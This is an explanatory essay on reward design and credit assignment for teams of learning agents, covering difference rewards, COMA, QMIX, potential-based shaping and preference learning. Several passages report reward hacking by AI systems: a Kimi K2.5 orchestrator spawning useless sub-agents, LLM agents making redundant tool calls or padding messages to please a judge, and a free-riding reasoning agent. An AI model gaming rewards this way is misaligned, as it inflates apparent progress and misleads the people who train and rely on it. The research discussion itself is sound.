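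An obvious fix is to penalize surface mounting for each task lost to overflow in assembly. The penalty must exceed 1 per lost task, because surface mounting still earns 1 for each task it sends. With a penalty of 2, sending 8 tasks earns 8 − 6 = 2 and sending 5 earns 5, so sending 5 is now better. But surface mounting is also penalized for decisions it does not make. If assembly slows to 3 tasks per step to save energy, surface mounting's reward for sending 5 falls from 5 to 1. The penalty is correct in the sense that surface mounting should slow down too, but the credit problem returns because assembly's decision caused the drop in surface mounting's reward.

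Mu and colleagues included this kind of penalty in their experiments. The hand-written scoring rule for surface mounting penalizes overflow at its own station and in assembly, and the rule for assembly penalizes overflow at its own station and in testing. Whoever wrote these rules had to know which stages could cause problems for which others.

With a single team reward the incentive to flood assembly disappears, since the 3 lost tasks count against everybody. What remains is the difficulty of learning from a number that also reflects two other machines. A designer choosing between local and team rewards is, to a large extent, choosing between these two problems. (A reward for each agent's effect on the team's total is an attempt to avoid both.)

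Agents that share a reward formula can still have different goals if they stop receiving rewards at different times. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed this in their traffic problem, where every vehicle receives the same reward for outflow, but only until it leaves the road. In their example, two vehicles each either enter the bottleneck or wait. If both enter, they cause congestion and each receives 1. If only one enters, the outflow is worth 2, but that vehicle has left the road and receives nothing. Each cell below lists the first vehicle's reward first.

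| | Second vehicle enters | Second vehicle waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle enters** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **First vehicle waits** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Waiting never earns less than entering and sometimes earns more, so it is an equilibrium for both vehicles to wait forever, with no traffic flowing. If vehicles kept receiving the reward after leaving, both would get 2 whenever one of them entered, and this equilibrium would disappear. Vinitsky and colleagues decided against rewarding departed vehicles because those rewards would depend mostly on what other vehicles did. Instead, they sent each departing vehicle back to the entrance during training so that no vehicle stopped receiving the reward, and they turned this rerouting off for testing. They use the two-vehicle game to argue for this design and do not describe a trained fleet that lingered.

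*SAT-MARL* (2020) examined the effect of leaving parts of a task out of the reward by comparing several hand-written rewards that covered more or less of a simulated factory's specification. Teams of up to four agents solved the task without much trouble, but teams of six and eight broke more of the constraints. The reward that contained every component improved compliance in all the scenarios but slowed learning in some, especially with eight agents. Starting with a basic reward and adding components once the agents had begun to converge could raise compliance without hurting performance, although the result seemed to depend on the timing and size of each addition.

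### Farming a reward that repeats

Designers often add small payments for steps along the way, because a reward that arrives only at the end teaches slowly. The risk is that an agent can collect the small payment over and over. Su and colleagues open with robots that assemble furniture and learn to pick up and drop the same screw for points. The scene is an invented illustration, not a report of an experiment, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. If a pick-up earns 1 and the robot manages one every second step, the discounted return at γ = 0.99 is

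1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 50

If finishing the table ends the episode, the reward for finishing has to make up for the roughly 50 points the agents could still earn from pick-ups. A designer who set it at 10, thinking ten times the reward for a pick-up was generous, would get no finished tables.

In a team, a loop that exploits the reward can involve several agents. A designer who wants smooth handoffs might reward each one, and two robots could then pass a screw back and forth repeatedly. Each pass would look like cooperation, and neither robot's record would look strange on its own.

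A real case comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose language model Kimi K2.5 can direct a team. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and starts sub-agents that work on them in parallel. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, give its reward as

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The last term measures how well the team solved the task. The other two are there because of unwanted behaviour.

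With the task reward alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. The report calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum, and Kimi's announcement calls it "a common failure mode". It is a failure of learning in the sense used above, since an orchestrator that never delegates can't learn that delegating can work. The parallel term rewards it for starting sub-agents.

That reward made a specification failure possible, because an orchestrator can increase it by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work meaningfully. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and classify it as reward hacking. They therefore added the finish term, which rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. An orchestrator could presumably exploit this term too, by handing out trivial subtasks. As a further safeguard, the training procedure gradually reduces both weights to zero,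 so that only task performance counts at the end.

The Kimi Team also limited the time a job could take, and measured that time so that adding idle sub-agents would not reduce it. For each stage, they count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 4 steps each, the stage counts as 5 steps. Adding ten more sub-agents that do nothing useful leaves the count at 5.

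On broad searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its accuracy score rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. The case provides more limited evidence about reward hacking. The Kimi Team name the behaviour and explain the term that counters it, but their account of the reward has no figures on how often the behaviour occurred or what happened without the term. The evidence is also limited because only the orchestrator learned. The sub-agents stayed fixed, partly to avoid the problem of dividing credit among them.

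Similar behaviour occurs elsewhere in teams of language models. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys 84 works and finds agents that make redundant tool calls when each successful call earns a reward, and agents that write longer messages when a judge scores the messages. Some methods counter the redundant calls by making the reward for a call depend on the final result. Zhang argues that every added reward term gives the agents one more thing to exploit, while usually only the task result can be checked against a known right answer. People set the weights by hand in every surveyed method that combined several kinds of reward.

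### Free-riding and lost roles

When an agent under a purely shared reward lets its teammates do the work, it more likely failed to learn during training that its help mattered than had the wrong incentive. The incentive is usually not at fault, even though it appears to be, because the idle agent receives the same reward as everyone else, and that reward would be higher if it helped.

The incentive goes wrong when agents share the gains but bear their own costs. Suppose four agents split the team's gains equally, and an effort that costs one agent 1 adds 3 to the total. That agent gets back 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25, while the team has a net gain of 2. This is a specification failure because every agent does better by staying idle.

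Misplaced credit can lead an agent to free-ride, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied a team of two agents that solves mathematics problems. A planning agent breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both run on the same model with different instructions. The training method, ReMA, rewards only the final outcome and assigns that reward equally to every turn. After training, the reasoning agent often replied with a blank or repeated what the planning agent had written.

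To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much the next message changed. Before training, both agents influenced the messages that followed. Afterwards, the reasoning agent's influence had fallen well below the planner's. The team's score on 500 problems went from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 after it, and an instruction not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6. These differences amount to three and six problems, so the scores are weak evidence on their own, and the loss of influence is the stronger finding.

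The reward did not cause the laziness, since it recorded correct answers and an idle partner does not produce more of those. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's effect by its number of turns. Each turn counts for a half in a correct two-turn attempt but only a quarter in a correct four-turn attempt. Training therefore reinforces the shorter exchange more strongly, and exchanges with a lazy partner tend to be short. (The researchers say that short attempts also have the advantage when both fail, but the formula seems to imply the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number also makes the penalty per turn larger.) Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it.

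*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) points to another route to failure. When an agent constantly adjusts to a teammate whose behaviour keeps changing during training, one of the two can end up contributing nothing.

In the mathematics team, two roles had in effect become one. The same happened in the question-answering team described earlier, which stopped calling its search agent, and it happens when an orchestrator never delegates. None of these is strictly a specification failure, because the reward for a correct result still favoured using the whole team well.

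Shared training does not always conflict with specialised roles. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained a tool-using agent and a code-writing agent together and reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 16 per cent for agents that had trained separately and then worked as a team. Swapping the two trained policies cut accuracy to 6 per cent, so the agents had learned quite different jobs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) goes further and trains every agent on one collective reward with no individual credit, leaving the agents to learn their roles and hierarchy. It contrasts this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose training adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's result. If the collective reward is enough, a collaboration bonus is unnecessary and adds another term that agents might exploit.

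Whether a missing role counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) applied one training recipe to several games. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody keeps the river clean, seven agents divided the work without role labels. Three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the team earned a high reward with no coordination, because each cook could reach everything it needed. That is a success if the designer wanted meals, but if the designer was using the game to produce cooks that work together, the reward was specified for the wrong goal, and the designer would not have seen this from the high score.

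## Keeping one reward and repairing it

Researchers who keep a single team reward usually assume that the designer can say what the whole team should achieve. They see the difficulty as turning that objective into a signal each agent can learn from. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, start from a "world utility" G, a function that scores everything the team might do. In a communication network, G could measure the overall quality of service. They then look for individual reward functions that make G high when every agent pursues its own reward.

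### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Their best-known answer is the difference reward. If z is the joint action of the team, agent i receives

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where z₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as standing still. The reward is positive if the team did better than it would have done with agent i on its default.

Because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, Dᵢ and G rise or fall by the same amount when agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs. Agent i therefore cannot gain at the team's expense, as surface mounting could when it earned a reward for every task it sent to assembly.

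The subtraction also removes noise. In the earlier example of two agents whose contributions x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the team reward has a correlation of only 0.0995 with the first agent's contribution. If d₁ is what the first agent would contribute on its default action, then

D₁ = (x₁ + x₂) − (d₁ + x₂) = x₁ − d₁

The second agent's contribution cancels and the correlation becomes 1. Unlike scaling up the first agent's term, this leaves the task as it was.

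The cancellation is only partial when the agents' actions interact. In the two-machine line, suppose slow is the default. If the second machine runs fast, the first raises the team reward from 4 to 10 by running fast, so its own reward is 6. If the second runs slow, the first cuts the team reward from 6 to 0 by running fast, so its own reward is −6. The first machine should still run fast only if the second does so more than half the time, as under the team reward. Both machines running slow also remains an equilibrium, so a team can get stuck there under either reward.

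Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested the idea in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* on 168 agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors. The best arrangement puts six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total value of about 13.2.

A natural individual reward is an equal share of the night's value. An agent on the crowded night earns almost nothing under this reward, but it would earn 0.31 as the seventh visitor on a good night, so it moves. Everyone else on the crowded night has the same reason to move, and the agents end up spread evenly over nights that are all too full. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor earns about −0.03, because its arrival lowers the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent stays on the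 crowded night.

In a typical run, the weekly total after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. The team reward did reach the optimum eventually, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. The equal shares add up exactly to G and still gave the worst result, so a designer who divides a team reward among the agents has not necessarily aligned them with it. (The bar's visitors were all of one kind, so the experiment shows the effect of numbers and not of differences.)

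### The price of the counterfactual

Somebody has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. With a simulator, this means extra runs for every agent. The designer also has to choose a default action, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note can be hard in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. For instance, the machines in the phone factory have no "off" action to use as the default.

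Any default keeps the agent aligned with G, but some leave more noise than others. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert therefore also tried subtracting the average result over the agent's possible actions. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose errors were meant to cancel. With 100 devices, the averaged version did best, and agents on the team reward had difficulty learning. With 1,000 devices, the averaged version beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty.

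Delayed effects can break the alignment argument if the designer compares rewards only within one step. The argument holds for a single decision, or for a counterfactual that follows the consequences to the end of the episode. But a board that surface mounting finishes now cannot leave the phone line for at least two more steps, so surface mounting's speed does not affect how many phones the line finishes in the current step. The phone count therefore cancels out of its difference reward at every step, leaving only energy and overflow. Surface mounting would then have no reason to run fast except to keep its own queue from overflowing. To credit each choice properly by simulation, the designer would have to rerun the rest of the episode for each of the 750 choices that three agents make in 250 steps.

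Learning the counterfactual avoids most of these reruns. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) compares Dr.Reinforce, which knows the reward function, with a version that learns to predict the reward from experience. In a task where rovers spread out over landmarks, both did well with three rovers, but with eight only Dr.Reinforce still learned good policies. In a predator-prey task, the learned version matched or nearly matched Dr.Reinforce. Dr.Reinforce adds up one-step differences, so it also seems to miss delayed effects, although the paper describes the subtracted term as an unbiased baseline.

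Yang, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Individual Difference Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also train a network to estimate the reward, but they compare each agent's action with the best one it could have taken and add the difference to the full team reward. Their teams won 40 per cent of battles on two very hard StarCraft maps on which five other methods failed. Because the sum includes the team reward, it still contains noise from the other agents, and the comparison with other methods does not show how much better the difference would do alone.

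### COMA's baseline

Foerster and colleagues' own method, COMA, estimates the counterfactual with a critic. This is a network that sees the whole team's situation during training and predicts Q(s, u), the expected return when the team takes joint action u in state s and then follows its current policies. Each agent learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action agent i could have taken, each weighted by how likely the agent was to take it, while the other agents' actions stay fixed.

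Suppose the first machine in the two-machine line runs fast 40 per cent of the time and the second is running fast. The baseline is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so running fast scores +3.6 and running slow scores −2.4. COMA needs no default action. Because Q includes later rewards, surface mounting also gets credit for phones that leave the line several steps later. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting the baseline does not bias the update, because the baseline does not depend on the action agent i took.

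A critic of this kind can in principle represent any pattern of payoffs, but it is hard to learn accurately, including for actions the agents rarely take. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fully centralised critic impractical for more than a handful of agents. In Castellini and colleagues' predator-prey task, COMA struggled to learn anything useful with eight agents. COMA is also guaranteed to reach only a locally optimal policy, so it can still converge to a poor equilibrium.

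COMA now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, but the problem it addressed, crediting individual agents for a shared result, has returned in the training of language-model teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards each agent for the change in the joint result when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed. The best current evidence for this kind of credit is probably the comparison described earlier, which found a clear benefit in teams of nine but none in teams of three.

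Measuring each agent's contribution by removing it from the team gives too little credit to agents that can replace each other. If either of two agents could have solved the problem alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit for a success. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over the different orders in which the agents could have joined the team. Each of the two agents would then get half the credit.

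A full Shapley value can break the alignment that made difference rewards attractive, even though it looks fairer. Suppose agent A can act as a specialist or a generalist. With A as a specialist, the team scores 1 with agent B's help, but A scores 0 alone. With A as a generalist, the score is 0.8 with or without B. B scores 0 alone. A's Shapley value is 0.5 as a specialist, the average of 0 and 1, and 0.8 as a generalist, so A would get a larger reward as a generalist even though the team does better with a specialist. This is a serious drawback for a team of unlike agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* combines its marginal credit with a reward for the team's accuracy and another for correct tool use. The accuracy term may reduce the problem, but the designer has to set weights again.

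Zhang argues that a team reward alone is not enough for language-model teams, partly because their runs can involve up to 1,500 coordinated steps. In such runs, equal credit gives a decisive message the same weight as routine chatter. Zhang offers a rule of thumb, not a tested ranking, for choosing a credit method based on factors such as whether the agents have different roles.

### Splitting the value among the agents

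Value decomposition leaves the team reward unchanged and splits up the prediction of future reward. Each agent i has its own function Qᵢ, which scores its actions from what it has observed. In value decomposition networks, or VDN, the team's value is the sum

Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Training adjusts the individual functions until their sum predicts the team's return. Each agent then picks the action that its own function scores highest, and together these choices maximise the sum.

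QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues developed, replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the scores in a curved way and can change the combination with the state. It has one constraint:

∂Q(team)/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

In QMIX, raising one agent's score can never lower the team's value, so each agent can still choose for itself. Suppose a team earns 1 if both agents help and 0 otherwise. No sum of individual scores gives the correct values for all four combinations of choices, but QMIX can represent them as the smaller of the two agents' scores.

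Neither method can represent the rewards of the two-machine line, because the better speed for each machine depends on the other's speed. The table compares the true rewards with each method's closest fit, weighting all four joint actions equally. Two QMIX fits are equally close.

| Joint action | True reward | VDN | QMIX, one fit | QMIX, another fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
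| Only second fast | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Only first fast | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both fast | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

VDN scores the first machine's two speeds equally, so its values don't favor either one. One QMIX fit leads both machines to run fast, which is the right choice even though two of its values are wrong. The other leads the first machine to run slow and the second to run fast, for a true reward of 4. *MAVEN* (2019) notes that QMIX can learn a good policy even when it cannot represent the true values. But *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives an example in which QMIX values the best joint action at −12 when it is worth 8, even after trying every action and with unlimited computing power.

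QMIX worked well in practice despite the restriction. On simulated StarCraft battles, Rashid and colleagues found that it beat VDN, COMA and independent learning, with notable gains on harder maps and in teams of different unit types. However, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that methods with this constraint still struggle when the best action depends strongly on what the other agents do. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the constraint from QMIX. The network can then represent any combination of the individual scores, but the design no longer guarantees that the agents' separate choices form the best joint action.

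### Intermediate rewards that leave the equilibria alone

Credit assignment also has a time dimension, which is why designers add intermediate rewards. Potential-based shaping is a way to add them without making loops profitable, such as the one in which furniture robots pick up and drop the same screw. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. For each move from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra

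F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Suppose holding the screw has a potential of 1 and not holding it has a potential of 0, with γ at 0.99. Picking up the screw earns 0.99. Dropping it one step later costs 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the loop earns nothing. With the original bonus of 1 per pick-up, it was worth about 50.

The same cancellation happens along any path. The potential each move adds is subtracted again at the next, so the total extra return is

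Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

This depends only on the starting state s₀, not on what the agents do. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses this argument to prove that potential-based shaping of any number of agents leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proves the converse, that a state-based bonus of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

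The shaping term has to use the same discount factor as the training. *SAT-MARL*, which compared hand-written rewards for a simulated factory, used 1.0 in the shaping term and 0.95 in most of the training. It reports that the mismatch had a negligible practical effect, though the screw loop would then yield a small net reward of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 each time round.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium a team reaches. In Devlin and Kudenko's test game, one agent first chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the team earns 10 if both agents then pick the same action and loses 10 otherwise. Without shaping, the agents learned the 10-point solution 72 per cent of the time. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100 per cent. A potential that favoured the losing outcome lowered it to 0 per cent, but those agents settled on the safe 9 points because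 losing 10 was still not an equilibrium.

The researchers also tried a bonus that did not have the potential-based form, giving 10 points for entering the risky route and 30 for reaching the losing outcome. Failing to coordinate now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for coordinating, so the agents learned to reach the losing outcome. A bonus without the potential-based form can therefore make a team pursue something nobody wanted, whereas a bad potential may keep it from finding its best solution.

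Potentials can also encode roles. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested schemes in a simulated football exercise that encouraged players to take specific roles or keep their distance from teammates. Some recent methods aim to avoid writing the potential by hand. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds it from images, and *MARS-RA* (2026) turns a ranking of the agents' contributions into a potential that changes during training. *MARS-RA* has a weight to tune, but a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential, so a wrong weight should affect learning without changing the equilibria. *ARMS* (2026) generates its shaping automatically and reports better results than both unshaped training and potential-based shaping on several tasks with rare rewards.

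### Mixing individual and team rewards

Many designers do something simpler and add a reward for each agent to the team's reward. This is reasonable when the individual part reflects a real downside of the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Teams with PALO Bounds* (Ceren, Doshi and He, 2018) describes two robots that turn until they face each other. The team receives 100 when they are aligned and −1 otherwise. One robot loses 2 for turning and 1 for sending an infrared signal, while the other loses 3 for either.

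Each robot's reward is the team's reward minus its own cost. A robot's action does not change its partner's cost within a single step, so leaving that cost out removes noise and keeps the robot aligned with the total, as a difference reward does.

Individual rewards are riskier when they are only hints about how to do the task. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn that such rewards can shift the agents' objective and add weights to tune, and that sharing them across the team makes credit assignment harder. In one of their tests, three agents had to reach a small target together. The researchers added the usual penalties for distance and collisions. The distance penalty helped at first, but the agents were larger than the target and could not all reach it without colliding. Agents that learned only from the individual rewards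 became less likely to complete the task as training went on.

Training agents on the team reward alone also failed in that test, because they almost never reached the target together by chance and so learned nothing useful. In simulated five-a-side football, where the team reward came only from goals, extra rewards for passing, shooting and keeping the ball raised the score quickly, but agents trained on those rewards alone began to score fewer goals after about 15 million training steps. Agents trained on the sum of both kinds of reward kept improving but never caught up with those trained on goals alone.

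Wang and colleagues' method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies, one trained on its individual reward and one on the team reward. The individual policy explores, and the team policy learns from what it finds. Early in training, IRAT pulls the team policy towards the individual one, and later it pulls the individual policy towards the team one. In football, IRAT reached six goals a game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. By the end, training on goals alone had reached about the same level. The individual rewards sped up training in football but did not make the final team better. In the target task, learning could not start without them.

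### Learners built for unlike agents

Some researchers leave the reward unchanged and change how the agents learn from it. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) criticise the common practices of sharing one network among all agents, which works badly when the agents have different abilities, and updating all agents at once.

Their example of the second habit has two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each agent currently chooses 0 more than 60 per cent of the time. Each would do better by switching to 1 if the other stayed as it is, so if they update at the same time, both switch and the team gets −1, the worst result. If they update in turn, the first switches to 1, the second responds by choosing 0, and the team earns 2.

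Zhong and colleagues' HARL algorithms give every agent its own network and update the agents one after another. The theory guarantees that the joint return never falls and that training converges to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. In tests with unlike agents, the algorithms generally outperformed standard methods, by a wider margin the more the agents differed. On StarCraft tasks with mostly similar units, the results were comparable or better. All of these results used one joint reward, so at least some of mixed teams' trouble with a shared reward comes from the learning algorithm.

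### The objective is still unwritten

None of these methods helps the designer decide what G should be. If the energy weight in the phone factory is ten times too high, difference rewards will train each machine to help run the line too slowly, and potential-based shaping will preserve the equilibria of the wrong task. Better credit assignment may even make the result worse, since agents that optimise more effectively are more likely to find a flaw in the reward. The designer also still has to decide how much newly mapped ground is worth an hour of guarding. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that, before starting, designers "must be able to rank all possible worldlines of the system at hand", where a worldline is a complete history of the team.

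They reasonably reply that the design task is not well defined without this. A designer who cannot say which of two results is better has a problem that no training method will solve. They also point out that all that matters about a utility function is how it ranks the possible histories. Ranking sounds easier than choosing exact weights, but it is enough only when the designer knows what each policy will lead to. If one policy always gives a moderate result and another gives an excellent or a poor one with equal probability, ranking the three results does not settle which policy is better. The designer needs numbers again in such cases, which are common because most reinforcement learning involves chance.

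The defenders' stronger argument is that G is often easy to write. Several of the failures described earlier, such as a team ceasing to call its search agent, happened under a simple reward for correct answers, so rewriting the objective would not have helped. G is also easy to write for games, traffic flow and other tasks with one agreed measure of success. The argument is much weaker for teams whose members have separate goals, or for qualities such as smooth handoffs, because nobody has a satisfactory G for them.

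## Learning the reward from comparisons of whole teams and from demonstrations

A factory manager who cannot write a formula for a smooth handoff may still be able to watch two recordings of the line and say which went better. In preference-based learning, a teacher, which can be a person, a language model or a hand-written scoring rule, judges which of two behaviours is better, and a reward model fitted to those judgements replaces the written reward. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, consider such comparisons much easier to obtain than rewards. That is plausible for teams but largely untested. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, found no human-labelled preference data for multi-agent learning, and in the experiments below the teacher is a computer program, usually one that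 is given a score for each run.

### From choices to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two total rewards into the probability that the teacher prefers one behaviour to the other. If runs A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the teacher compares two short runs of the phone factory. Run A finishes 10 phones, loses no tasks and uses 150 units of energy, so its total is 5 − 3 = 2. Run B finishes 8 phones, loses one task and uses 100 units, so its total is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The model predicts that the teacher will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If A's total were 2 higher than B's, it would predict 88 per cent, and if the totals were equal, 50 per cent.

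Training infers rewards from the teacher's choices. The reward model gives every step a number, and the cross-entropy loss for a comparison is −ln of the probability, calculated from these numbers, of the teacher's actual choice. With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the teacher chose A and 1.31 if it chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

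Adding the same constant to both totals does not change the predicted preference, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. They can still be used to estimate the gap between two totals, because the teacher chooses A more consistently when the gap is larger. This partly answers the earlier objection that a ranking is not enough when results depend on chance. Suppose the teacher prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to a third run, C, 88 per cent of the time. If C is worth 0, then B is worth 2 and A is worth 3. A policy that always produces B is therefore better than one that produces A or C with equal probability, which averages 1.5.

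The inference fails if the teacher wavers for another reason, such as missing something in a recording. It also fails if the teacher never wavers, as when a scoring rule always picks the better run. The loss then keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between the two runs' rewards, so training needs an extra term to keep the rewards from growing without limit.

Researchers first developed this approach for single agents. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained agents on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In the usual loop, the agent acts, the teacher compares recordings of its behaviour, and the agent learns from a reward model updated with those comparisons. The next recordings show the agent's new behaviour, so the teacher has a chance to reject anything the reward model scores too highly.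 Most of the multi-agent work is offline. It uses a fixed set of recordings and choices, so the teacher never sees what the trained team does.

Each comparison is also harder to interpret for a team than for a single agent. In the cooking game Overcooked, two agents act for 400 steps, so an episode's total reward is the sum of 800 individual rewards. From a comparison of two full episodes, we can infer only which total is probably larger.

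### Why recordings of good play are not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a fixed set of comparisons is enough to find a Nash equilibrium in games whose players may have different rewards. For a single agent, the recordings only need to cover the best policy well. Zhang and colleagues used two small games to prove that the equivalent condition is not enough for several agents.

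In both games, one player chooses up or down and wants a high number, while the other chooses left or right and wants a low one.

| Joint action | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Up, left** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Up, right** | 1 | 0 |
| **Down, left** | 0 | 1 |
| **Down, right** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1, up is better for the first player and left is better for the second, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is up and left. In game 2, the equilibrium is down and right. Suppose the recordings contain only these two joint actions. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so the teacher is equally likely to prefer either one, and the learner could not work out which game it is playing even from a million comparisons.

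We can measure the effect of this ignorance with the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. If the learner recommends up with probability p and left with probability q, the gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in game 1 and (p + q)/2 in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so any recommendation has a gap of at least one half in at least one of the games.

A recording of up and right would settle the matter at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore require unilateral coverage, meaning data that show an equilibrium and also what happens when each agent alone departs from it. Let U(π) measure how uncertain the data leave the rewards and state changes that a joint policy π would encounter. (*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with falsified choices, also requires coverage of both.) Covering an equilibrium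 π* means that U(π*) is small. Unilateral coverage means that

max U(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) over every agent i and every policy πᵢ

is small. This asks for much less than covering everything the team could do. The phone factory has 27 joint actions, but an equilibrium in which each machine has a fixed speed, together with every departure by one machine, accounts for only 7. With ten such machines, it would be 21 out of 59,049.

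The proof that unilateral coverage suffices uses an algorithm that deliberately overestimates every policy's Nash gap. For each agent, it takes the highest return the agent could plausibly get by deviating from the policy and subtracts the lowest it could plausibly get by following it. For the equilibrium, the data are enough to estimate both returns accurately, so the estimated gap is close to zero. The algorithm picks the policy with the smallest estimated gap, which can be no larger than the equilibrium's. The true gap of that policy is smaller still, so the policy is close to an equilibrium.

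Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm is not computationally efficient. In practice, whoever collects the data also needs a fair idea of the equilibrium before they can record departures from it.

The two-game example depends on a conflict of interest. If a team has one shared reward, a designer can treat it as a single agent that chooses joint actions, and good coverage of the best joint policy is then enough in principle. No agent gains by deviating from that policy on its own, because it would share the loss. The theorem therefore matters most for agents with separate goals. Zhang and colleagues' experiments all train cooperating agents, so they are a better test of whether varied data help a reward model than of the theorem itself.

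### What different recordings taught the agents

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method that fits a reward model and then trains the team on it with VDN (described in the previous section). They had to add two terms to make it work.

Zhang and colleagues' smoothing term penalises the squared difference between the rewards predicted for neighbouring steps. This discourages the reward model from putting all the reward at the last step. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on total reward, so such a model fits the choices as well as one that rewards progress along the way, but agents learn much more slowly from it. The penalty also discourages the model from relying on the opening moves that expert teams often share, instead of on what makes those teams good.

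The pessimism term keeps the agents close to behaviour in the reward model's training data. At each step, it adds β log π_b(s, a) to the reward, where π_b estimates how often the recorded agents took action a in state s. With β = 1, the term lowers the reward by 0.7 for an action they took half the time and by 4.6 for one they took 1 per cent of the time.

The recordings came from expert teams trained on the true reward, less-trained teams, teams acting at random, and expert teams with one less-trained member. The simulated teacher applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the true returns, so it sometimes chose the worse run. It made about 9,600 comparisons for Overcooked and 384,000 for each of the other tasks, far more than anyone would ask of a person. In Reference, the second task in the table, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other knows. Higher returns are better in both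 tasks.

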